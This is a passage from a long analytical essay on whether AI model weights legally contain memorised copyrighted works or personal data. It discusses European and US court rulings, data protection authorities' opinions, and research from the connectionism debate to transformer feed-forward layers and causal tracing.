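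The Getty ruling is therefore weak evidence about what image models contain in general. The judge described Stable Diffusion's weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training, which is probably a fair description of what the model kept of nearly all its training images. But a few were memorised. When researchers entered the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the model produced a grainy copy of one training photograph, so by the extraction criterion some version of it contained that picture. Getty did not show that any of its own images had been memorised.

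If GEMA had brought Getty's evidence to Munich, it would have failed at the start because it would have had no matching outputs. It is less certain how the High Court would have handled GEMA's evidence. The judge asked whether the model stored or reproduced a work, and the parties could at least have disputed this if the model output nine lyrics on request. The two courts disagree less about the law than the results suggest, because they worked from different facts. The facts in London depended largely on what Getty chose to argue.

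Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* says the hearing is scheduled for a week in November 2026. The appeal raises a broader question than the Munich case did. If Getty is right, a model can be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, even if nothing of the photographs remains in the weights. A developer who trained a model abroad on unlicensed pictures could then not bring it into the UK, and extraction tests would be irrelevant.

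### Six songs and the comparison with JPEG

In July 2026 the Munich court applied its reasoning to music. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs from a short description, over six well-known compositions. Conventus Law reports that the court largely sided with GEMA. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists the four infringements the court found: copying for training in the United States, reproduction through memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs themselves. The court also forbade Suno to produce close imitations of the six songs without permission, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*.

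Suno argued that its model was too small to hold its training data. This is true of large models generally, but it doesn't show that the model hadn't stored the six songs at issue. According to Conventus Law, the court replied that GEMA had never claimed the model stored everything, and that research links memorisation of a work to how often it appears in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B's recitation of *Harry Potter* supports that link.

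Sound recordings raise a problem that lyrics don't, because Suno's model produces a new recording in which a listener recognises the song, rather than the original recording. The court compared this to JPEG and MP3 files. A program that saves a photograph as a JPEG cuts it into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block by 64 numbers, which record how gradually or sharply the brightness changes across it. It then rounds those numbers, many to zero, which permanently discards fine detail. An MP3 encoder similarly drops sounds that people are unlikely to notice. None of the numbers in the JPEG is the brightness of a pixel, and nobody can recover the original photograph exactly, but people still regard the file as a copy of it.

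The comparison rebuts two common objections, that a model holds only numbers and that it holds nothing exact. Conventus Law reports that the court did not require an exact copy, because audio models discard detail by design. Which parts of a work the model took over matters more than how much it took. This relaxes the earlier ruling, in which the court described the lyrics as taken over "completely".

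The JPEG analogy breaks down when applied to the whole training set. A JPEG encoder treats every photograph alike, so any photograph that goes in comes out recognisable. But Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, and it retained almost nothing of the second. Franceschelli and colleagues, who treat training as a form of compression, suggest that the weights may be a reproduction or, more probably, a derivative work of the training data. Such a label may fit the training data as a whole, but it doesn't establish whether the weights retain a particular book.

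Another difference is that a JPEG gives the same picture to everyone who opens it, while Suno's model makes a different song on each run. The evidence in the Suno case came from repeating identical prompts between 4 and 176 times, so some of the resemblance may have come from picking the closest match. Picking one recording out of 176 adds at most 7.5 bits of information, since 2 to the power of 7.5 is about 181. If each note of a tune takes 3 bits to specify, a 30-note melody takes 90 bits, so the selection could account for two or three notes.

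That calculation assumes that the tune matches note for note. If near matches count, chance becomes a more plausible explanation, because many pop songs share chord sequences and melodic turns, and 176 attempts give a resemblance more opportunities to appear. A better test would use the control that Cooper and colleagues used for novels, running the same kinds of prompt the same number of times for songs released after the model's training and measuring how often listeners recognised one of those songs in the output.

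### A copy that appears only some of the time

The American argument for treating a model as a copy predates the German rulings. Cooper and Grimmelmann start from the US Copyright Act, which defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known ..." and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A disk that holds the weights is a material object, the weights are stable, and a computer running the model is a machine that can reproduce the work. So on their view, a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it from the moment training ends, and a user who later extracts the text reveals copying that took place during training.

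They reject the comparison with a video recorder, which makers of copying equipment have long relied on. A recorder can copy any film, but only if someone puts the film in, whereas a model reproduces only the works it has memorised, and its user doesn't need to have a copy.

Their definition of memorisation covers any means of reconstruction. This suits computer scientists who want to know what is in the weights, but it is awkward for a court, because a developer could never be sure that a model was not a copy of something. Cooper has since returned to the problem with the copyright scholar Mark Lemley. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) find the statute and the case law largely unhelpful, because copyright law has never had to decide whether stored information that *might* produce a work is a copy of that work. They predict that courts will take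 a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. They call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of the American cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

Nobody has said exactly how easy "straightforward" has to be. The examples below run from easy to practically impossible.

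| Text and model | What a person has to do | Straightforward? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine lyrics, OpenAI's models | Ask for them | Yes |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | Supply the opening words and chapter headings, and run a search program | Probably |
| A 50-token passage with a probability of 0.1% | Supply the preceding text and sample about 700 times for an even chance | Doubtful |
| Faintest memorised passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B | Supply the preceding text and sample more than 10²⁰ times | No |

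A functional test gives sensible answers at both ends of this list. It also fits the way most people use the word "contain", since a file from which no one can get a song is of no use to a listener and no threat to a composer. But it makes the answer depend on things other than the weights. If someone publishes a better extraction method, a file that was not a copy could become one even though its weights hadn't changed. Conversely, a filter can make a lyric hard to get from a chatbot while anyone with access to the weights can still get it easily. A court would have to decide whether it was asking about the file or the product. For a downloadable model, only an answer about the file makes much sense, because users can remove a filter.

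Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition doesn't have these difficulties, but it is much harder to apply. Haviv and colleagues' example of an encrypted PDF whose key is lost shows how the two approaches differ. The file would count as a copy under a theory based on information, because the information is all there, but not under a functional test.

### Placing the infringement in the output

Other critics want courts to look for the copy in a model's outputs rather than its weights. On this view, a user starts each generation, chooses how specific to make the prompt and may supply part of the work, so a recognisable output shows that someone made a copy at that point, not that one existed beforehand. These critics can accept that weights encode information about training data and still deny that this amounts to storing a copy.

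Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the Munich court for holding, in his account, that the mere possibility of reconstructing a work from a model's parameters infringes copyright, even if the model contains no physical copy. He thinks this stretches the meaning of reproduction and defeats the purpose of the text and data mining exception. The legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz also maintains that a model does not contain copies as such. In TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, he recounts how early plaintiffs described models as databases full of infringing copies, then turned to memorisation once it became clear that this description was wrong.

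The critics are right that the user's contribution varies from case to case. If a tester pastes in half a page of a novel and gets the next two lines, it is fair to ask who did most of the copying. That objection is much weaker when the prompt is a song title. A model can still be a copy even if it outputs nothing until a user asks, just as a compressed file of a novel is a copy even though it is unreadable until someone opens it. Guadamuz is right that the plaintiffs changed their argument, but the newer version is more accurate, and it requires evidence about particular works that a claim about databases did not.

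The output theory is convenient because courts already know how to compare an output with a work, and they can do so without a theory of what is in the weights. The theory is weaker for downloadable models. On a strict version of it, a company that gave away a file from which anyone could print a popular novel would not have copied anything by doing so.

### The position in American courts

No US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of which challenge the use of works for training. Several early plaintiffs challenged the model itself, arguing that anything trained on their works must be a derivative work. Judges in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta* dismissed that claim. It differs from GEMA's claim because it would cover every work in the training data,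 including those of which the model kept nothing.

The *Andersen* plaintiffs, a group of artists, then amended their complaint to allege that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let them proceed. He wrote that the claim could survive at that stage even though the model might hold the works as mathematical representations. The ruling lets the artists try to prove their allegation but does not decide whether it is true.

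In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), authors suing Anthropic argued that its models retained compressed copies of their books. Judge William Alsup assumed this was true without deciding it, and still ruled that the training was fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. The authors had not alleged that any infringing text reached users. A model could therefore be a copy in the United States and still be lawful. The Munich court ruled out a similar defence when it held that memorisation falls outside the mining exception.

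Evidence of extraction has mattered in these cases even when nobody asked whether the model was a copy. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria noted that Meta's models would not produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even in response to prompts designed to extract them. Cooper and colleagues later found similarly little, measuring near-zero extraction for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. They extracted far more from J.K. Rowling's first *Harry Potter* book, which would have given her much stronger evidence than the plaintiffs had.

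Claims about outputs have got further in court. Judges in New York have let the *New York Times* and a group of authors proceed with allegations that OpenAI's outputs are substantially similar to their works, though a judge in California threw out a claim that *every* output infringes. The Third Circuit has ruled against a legal research start-up in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* stresses that the judges were careful to say the case was not about generative AI.

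### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for the whole EU, but the case now before it is poorly suited to doing so. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. It relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and claims no copyright in the articles. Its example is the answer Gemini gave when a user asked for a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the answer described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which the article mentioned.

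That example is weak evidence of what Gemini's weights contain. The chatbot can look up web pages while it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and any wording it takes from a fetched page comes from the input, just as it would if the prompt supplied the text. The invented pool isn't evidence of memorisation either, because an output has to match a work before anyone can argue that the model memorised it.

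On 3 November 2026, in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to decline the questions about training as hypothetical. He writes that nothing suggests Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an online use of a press publication. He still discusses training, including "the trained model in itself", but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his general conclusion that the mining exception generally permits developers to train on protected works. The Munich court could accept that conclusion, since it disagreed with OpenAI about what remains in the model after training.

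For the questions he wants the Court to answer, Szpunar looks at how the chatbot got the article and what it wrote. Google may infringe the publisher's right if Gemini got round a paywall or a block on automated collection, or if an answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone remains free to repeat facts. At the hearing, he had suggested considering the whole chain of actions together to decide where the damage occurred. In TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz took this as a proposal to stop separating training from outputs. Google's counsel objected that copyright consists of distinct rights. The written opinion covers training and the chatbot's answers in separate parts.

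An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule later. Eleonora Rosati, a copyright scholar whose work Szpunar cites, notes in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) that he himself warns against reading too much into his opinion. If the judges follow his advice, they will leave the status of memorised text in weights undecided. The two GEMA judgments come from a court of first instance. A German appeal court reviewing either one could refer that question to the court in Luxembourg, with evidence that Like Company never had.

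## When privacy law treats a model as personal data

Data protection law protects people rather than works, so it covers facts that copyright leaves anyone free to repeat, such as a person's date of birth. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information may be trivial or false. As *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, personal data keeps its legal status after publication, so a developer who trains a model on web pages is handling a great deal of it.

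A person is identifiable if someone can work out who they are by combining the information with other information. The GDPR counts only means "reasonably likely to be used", by the organisation in charge of the data or by anyone else, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If no such means would identify anybody, the information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

Suppose a hospital downloads a language model and keeps it on a server. If the weights contain personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis even to store the file, and the people concerned can demand to see their data in it or have that data corrected or erased. If the weights are anonymous, those rights apply only to the developer's training data, the text that hospital staff type in and the answers they get.

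### The Hamburg argument

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. HmbBfDI argues that when a program splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of them is information about a person. In training, the model learns probabilities for how tokens combine, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (*Mühe* is German for "effort"). HmbBfDI regards these relations as patterns of the language. It adds that the things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, have a targeted link to a person, and that weights have no such link.

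On this view, people can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no rights over the model itself. A company may also use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it.

HmbBfDI's observation about tokens applies to any text file. A computer stores the sentence "Mia Müller has lied" as codes for single letters, which mean even less than tokens do, but the file is still about her because the information lies in the order of the letters.

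Learned probabilities can preserve that order. HmbBfDI's example concerns one pair of tokens, but a language model computes each probability from all the preceding text. After "Mia Müller was born on", the probabilities might strongly favour one date out of thousands. Llama 3.1 70B holds almost all of a *Harry Potter* novel, so a model can also hold a sentence about Mia Müller. HmbBfDI objects that a model creates its output afresh each time instead of retrieving it, but a program that opens a compressed file does the same.

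HmbBfDI also cites Denmark's regulator, which compares a model to a statistical report. Such a report isn't personal data if it contains only aggregated results. The comparison is fair for most people who appear in the training data, since the weights can store only a small part of that data. It fails when an aggregate covers only one person. For example, a table of average incomes by street reveals the exact income of anyone who is the only resident of their street.

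Researchers have, however, extracted personal details from models. HmbBfDI replies that a plausible detail may match the training data by coincidence, that attacks take expertise ordinary users lack, and that overcoming a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany. These points matter because the Court disregards a means of identification that the law forbids or that takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. One research team estimated that its attack cost only $200. According to HmbBfDI, that sum covered 25 million queries but not the researchers' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of training data.

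HmbBfDI rightly warns that a model's output can match someone's personal data by coincidence. That is a reason to compare the model's answers with those of a model that never saw the data, but it doesn't justify assuming that every match is luck. Researchers need the comparison to prove that a model has memorised something, whereas a stalker who gets a telephone number from a model can check it by ringing it. Some personal data also comes out without any attack. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) notes that a user can ask ChatGPT who heads the Swiss data protection authority and get his name, although the prompt names nobody. HmbBfDI's argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a model probably holds nothing about most of the people in its training data.

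### The European Data Protection Board's test

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, whether a trained model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, concludes that it does not always do so. Training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in a mathematical form that differs from the original but still allows someone to recover it. Regulators therefore have to judge each model separately.

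Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide data about particular people. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

- someone extracts personal data about a person in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

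For a model to count as anonymous, the EDPB requires the likelihood of extracting personal data from it to be "insignificant" for "any data subject", so a low average likelihood isn't enough. If the training data mentions 50 million people and an attacker can extract details about one in 100,000 of them, the model exposes 500 people.

Whether a model contains someone's telephone number is then a question of probability. Suppose that, given the person's name, it produces the right eight-digit number 0.1% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 100 million attempts, so the weights clearly make this number more likely. A user who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong answer and have no reason to trust it. Over 10,000 attempts, however, the right number should appear about ten times, and it will stand out if the wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers.

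The likelihood also depends on who can use the model. The EDPB accepts that a regulator may reach different conclusions about a public model, which unknown numbers of people can attack by unknown methods, and one that only a company's employees can use. The conclusions could therefore differ even if the two model files were identical. But a company can't rely entirely on keeping its model private, because regulators should also consider possible leaks and unintended uses.

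Under privacy law, the developer has to show that the model contains no personal data, whereas in the Munich copyright case GEMA had to show that the model contained nine lyrics. If the regulator can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing a test is limited evidence because, as the EDPB notes, it shows resistance only to the attacks that the testers tried.

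France's regulator, CNIL, turns these principles into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Developers should first look for signs that memorisation is likely, such as names or exact dates of birth in the training data, duplicates, unusual individuals, and a large number of weights relative to the amount of data. The absence of these signs does not by itself prove that the model hasn't memorised personal data. In most cases, developers then have to attack their own model, starting with easy methods and moving on to harder ones. For example, CNIL says a language model trained on uncleaned web data needs such a test.

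Some attacks don't produce readable text. In another of CNIL's examples, a network learns from several households' energy use to recognise which appliances are running. If few of those households own a particular appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about their data than about data from other homes with the same appliance. An observer could use the difference to work out which households took part, which is called membership inference. HmbBfDI sets such attacks aside because they reveal what the developer used in training, not what the model stores. But taking part can itself be sensitive. If every record in a training set came from a cancer patient, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

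CNIL also accepts that a product can be anonymous even if the model inside it isn't. If a company surrounds the model with strong enough safeguards and its attack tests on the whole system recover no personal data, use of the system may fall outside the GDPR. The developer still has obligations for the model file.

### Data that is personal only for some people

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in a case unrelated to AI. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board invited shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to identify who wrote them. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them their data would go to Deloitte.

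In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person" (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). The case concerned pseudonymised comments that an EU agency, the SRB, had sent to Deloitte. The comments were personal data for the agency, which could identify who wrote them, but might not be for Deloitte if it had no realistic way of doing so. The agency still had to tell the commenters about the transfer, because that duty arose when it collected the comments.

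Two other points in the judgment bear on the Hamburg argument. The Court held that an opinion is so closely linked to the person who holds it that nobody needs to examine its content, purpose or effects to decide whom it relates to. So information doesn't always need the targeted function that HmbBfDI looks for. The Court also restated that impersonal data can become personal when its holder makes it available to people who can identify someone from it, both for those people and, indirectly, for the original holder.

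VISCHER argues that the prompt is the key to identifying people from a language model, and that the application determines whether anyone is likely to use that key. A factory that uses a model to summarise maintenance logs may never ask it about a person. But if the factory publishes the weights, people who know whom to ask about can download them. By the Court's reasoning, the weights could then be personal data for the factory too. However, courts might not extend a ruling about pseudonymised comments to weights, which are a very different kind of object.

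In November 2025 the European Commission tried to remove this knock-on effect by proposing a new definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, one sentence seems designed to stop data from becoming personal for the sender merely because the recipient can identify someone. A developer could then argue that the weights it published were personal data for some of the people who downloaded them but not for itself.

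The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change, advising that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). The member states' governments sided with them in October 2026, keeping the existing definition and adding standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the institutions can negotiate a final text (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The existing definition applies until they agree on a different one.

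### California's answer

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to say that personal information can exist in various formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This rules out the argument that weights by their nature cannot contain personal information. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (August 2024) warned that the Hamburg view could divide the US and the EU. After AB 1008 and the EDPB's opinion, the two look closer than that headline suggested.

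Read literally, though, California's phrase covers too much, because a program that prints random dates is capable of outputting anyone's birthday. To exclude that program, the law would also have to require that a system be more likely than chance to give the right answer.

California's act also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so a model that has memorised a person's details from a public web page might contain personal data under the GDPR but not personal information under California's act.

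### A birthday, a guess and a false accusation

Suppose a model usually outputs a private person's correct date of birth when given only their name. Fifty years contain about 18,000 dates, so luck can't explain this. If an otherwise identical model, trained without any documents about that person, does no better than chance, the date came from the first model's weights. That model contains the birthday by the extraction criterion, and probably contains personal data by the EDPB's test as well.

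A model can also infer a birth year that was not in its training data. If a user writes that a colleague finished school in Germany in 2005 and asks for her age, the model may correctly guess that she was born in 1986 or 1987. The user supplied the graduation year, and the weights supplied only a general rule about when Germans leave school, so a model trained on no data about her would do as well. The answer is still personal data because it is information about an identifiable woman, but erasing information about her from the weights would not stop the model from inferring it.

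If the user had instead typed only her name, and the model had memorised her school year from a class reunion page, the weights would contain one fact about her from which the model could derive another. The EDPB seems to cover this case too, since it includes information that people can obtain indirectly and personal data that a model infers statistically, accurate or not.

The hardest case is a false statement with no source. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

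The accusation is personal data once ChatGPT has produced it, even though it is false. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have mistakes corrected, which would make no sense if only true information counted. But the accusation may not have been in the weights. No training document reported the crime, so the model had no record of it to memorise. News stories about little-known people often involve a crime, and the model may have followed that pattern. The correct details about his family are more likely to have been in the weights, unless ChatGPT looked them up.

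Repeating the question would help show what the weights contributed. If the accusation appears in one answer in a thousand, and each answer gives a different life story, it is largely an accident of sampling. If it appears in most answers, however people phrase the question, the weights contain a disposition to produce that accusation about the man. He would then have good reason to want the model changed, even though there is no stored sentence to delete.

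The EDPB's wording leaves this case unclear. In one passage it requires that no output "relate to" the people whose data the developer used in training. An invented crime would count as such an output if the man appeared in the training data. The EDPB's summary of the test refers only to obtaining "such personal data", meaning data about people in the training set, which could be read to exclude inventions. Neither version covers a false story about somebody who never appeared in the training data.

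The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* suggests treating any output as personal data if people could reasonably relate it to an identifiable person, whether or not the developer had trained on data about that person. The institute's example is the sentence "Peter Smith is a journalist who was convicted of child abuse." Whether it concerns a particular Peter Smith depends on whether he is a journalist, how many journalists share his name and what else readers can find about him.

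The model's provider would be responsible if the model produced such output systematically and the information didn't come from the user. The provider wouldn't be responsible if, for example, a user wrote that his grandmother used to tell him about Peter Smith, the convicted journalist, and asked for the story, because the user supplied the accusation. Where the provider is responsible, whoever controls the model would have the same duties as if they held the output as stored data. This is close to treating a model's disposition to produce information as a record of that information, and it would give the Norwegian a claim without anyone having to find his supposed crime in the weights.

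### What people can demand

National Law Review reports that, in CNIL's view, people must be able to exercise their rights over models as well as training data, unless the model is anonymous. The right of access is awkward to apply to weights because a company can't search them for a name and print the entry, as it can with a customer database. It can prompt the model about the person and hand over the answers, but these will mix memorised facts with inferences and inventions, so the person could receive a false account of their life.

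Correction raises a similar problem. noyb's first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, also concerned false information from ChatGPT, in this case a date of birth. According to *Generative AI and Data Protection*, OpenAI neither corrected the date nor answered a request to know what data it was processing. If a model gives a wrong date because it memorised a faulty web page, there is something in the weights to correct. If it has no information about the birthday and guesses, correcting it means either training the model on the true date, which puts more personal data into the weights, or getting it to decline to answer. A person who values privacy will probably prefer that it decline.

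Erasure can only remove information that the model has stored. Deleting the class reunion page and retraining the model without it could remove a memorised school year, but it wouldn't prevent the model from generating a false claim that the person committed a crime. It might even make false claims more likely, since the model would have fewer true details to use. How much information a developer can remove without retraining is a technical question.

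EU legislators seem to accept that models can contain personal data and that removing it may be impractical. The Commission's proposal, quoted by Pinsent Masons, refers to sensitive data, such as health records, "memorised in the AI system or AI model". A developer that discovers such data would have to remove it. If that required re-engineering the model, the developer could instead prevent the model from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it. The European Law Institute would extend this approach to personal data generally. Developers would install filters without undue delay and remove the data once they could do so with proportionate effort, for example at the next major revision.

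To filter out answers about Mia Müller, a company has to keep a list with her name on it, so a request for erasure creates a new, readable record.

### Regulating outputs instead

Some people think the law should regulate a model's outputs and not its weights. HmbBfDI's position amounts to this in practice. A brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American free-market think tank, also argues that the law should address the disclosure of personal data in outputs.

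There is a good practical case for applying privacy law to a model's outputs rather than its weights. People learn about Mia Müller from a model only when it produces an answer about her, and regulators can read an answer far more easily than they can inspect billions of weights. An output rule also treats memorised, inferred and invented statements alike, which suits the people they concern. The Norwegian's reputation suffers equally whether ChatGPT copied the murder story from a web page or made it up. If weights count as personal data, every small business that downloads a model may also take on duties towards people it has never heard of and cannot find.

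As with copyright, a rule about outputs works much less well for a model that anyone can download. Many users are beyond the reach of any regulator, and the rule would apply only after someone had asked the model about, say, a patient's diagnosis. By then there might be thousands of copies of the model. HmbBfDI itself advises companies to guard against extraction attacks, though it doubts that the records attackers could obtain are personal data.

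The choice also affects whether a model can be used lawfully after unlawful training. HmbBfDI holds that a developer's violation never makes later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous by the time someone uses it. If personal data remains in the weights, the EDPB says a company deploying another developer's model should check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The EDPB's approach therefore gives developers a reason to prevent memorisation during training. A rule about outputs would do so only if filtering answers later were harder than preventing memorisation.

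## Whether facts are stored separately or spread across the network

A developer could erase one person's birthday from a model and leave everything else alone if that birthday had its own place in the weights. If all the facts share all the weights, changing one may disturb the rest.

Philosophers were arguing about this long before today's language models existed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 adjustable numbers in total. They encoded each statement as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property, and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.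 They then trained another network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs".

Ramsey and colleagues found that the two networks differed in many places, whereas in a database the extra statement would be one extra entry. They also found that no part of either network stood for any one statement. Each weight helped encode many statements.

### The argument from 1990

Their target was the everyday idea of belief. The argument runs as follows:

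1. In everyday thinking, beliefs are separate states. A man can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else, and one belief can cause an action in which another plays no part.
2. In a network like theirs, no separate part represents any one statement.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.
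4. If human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs in the everyday sense.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional and thought it too early to say whether human memory works that way. But language models are neural networks, so if the argument is sound, a model's weights might produce correct answers about dogs without storing any of those answers as a separate item.

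Most critics disputed the inference from spread-out storage to the claim that a stored statement has no effects of its own. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect on the body although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, similarly argues that a good high-level description can group together physically different mechanisms, so talk of beliefs could be sound even if it picks out no discrete states of processing. This fits an earlier account. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) holds that the numbers in connectionist networks correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use.

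Clark also offered a test for whether a belief caused an action, which is to ask whether the person would have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objects that the test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the morning train no longer runs and concludes from this that the butler is lying. If he had not known about the train, he might have remembered that the butler's hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. In that case, Clark's test wrongly implies that the belief about the train did not cause his conclusion.

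Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, answered with a working counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which someone can add or delete a single representation, even though the representation is distributed. A possible reply is that the parts of the network that act separately are not truly distributed.

Ramsey and colleagues had foreseen some of this. They considered whether a belief might be a disposition of the network to produce certain activations, and replied that the disposition behind one answer can't be separated from the disposition behind another. They also conceded that discovering a hidden code, in which each statement could be changed without changing the others, would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system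 can erase that sentence alone.

Comparing two separately trained networks is a poor way to look for such a code, because networks trained on identical statements from different random starting weights would normally also differ throughout. A better way would be to look for a change to one trained network that alters a single answer. Even then, some answers may have no separate record to alter. The 1990 network correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not among its training statements, so it can't have held a record of that statement. It probably accepted the statement because it had learned that cats resemble dogs.

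### Feed-forward layers as a lookup table

Thirty years later, researchers began to look for separate facts in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position by itself. The feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work much like a lookup table:

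FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of activations at the current position. Each row of the weight matrix K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. Multiplying x by a key gives a score for how well the text so far fits that key, and f turns negative scores into zero. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key's score. If the first key scores 2, the second scores 0.5 and the rest score zero or less, the output is 2v₁ + 0.5v₂.

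To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model. For each key, they collected the 25 highest-scoring pieces of training text and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these entries with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into recognisable pieces.

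The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most matched the next word of its key's strongest example at most 3.5% of the time, though this was far above chance. A typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of the individual values' top predictions.

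The table therefore has separate entries, but most of them aren't facts. "Television shows", for example, is a topic, and a particular fact about a programme would presumably come from adding hundreds of entries together. This is close to what Ramsey and colleagues described, except that people can recognise what many of the entries respond to.

### Moving a landmark

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole facts instead of single entries. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

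- In the normal run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
- In the damaged run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded activation state from the normal run.

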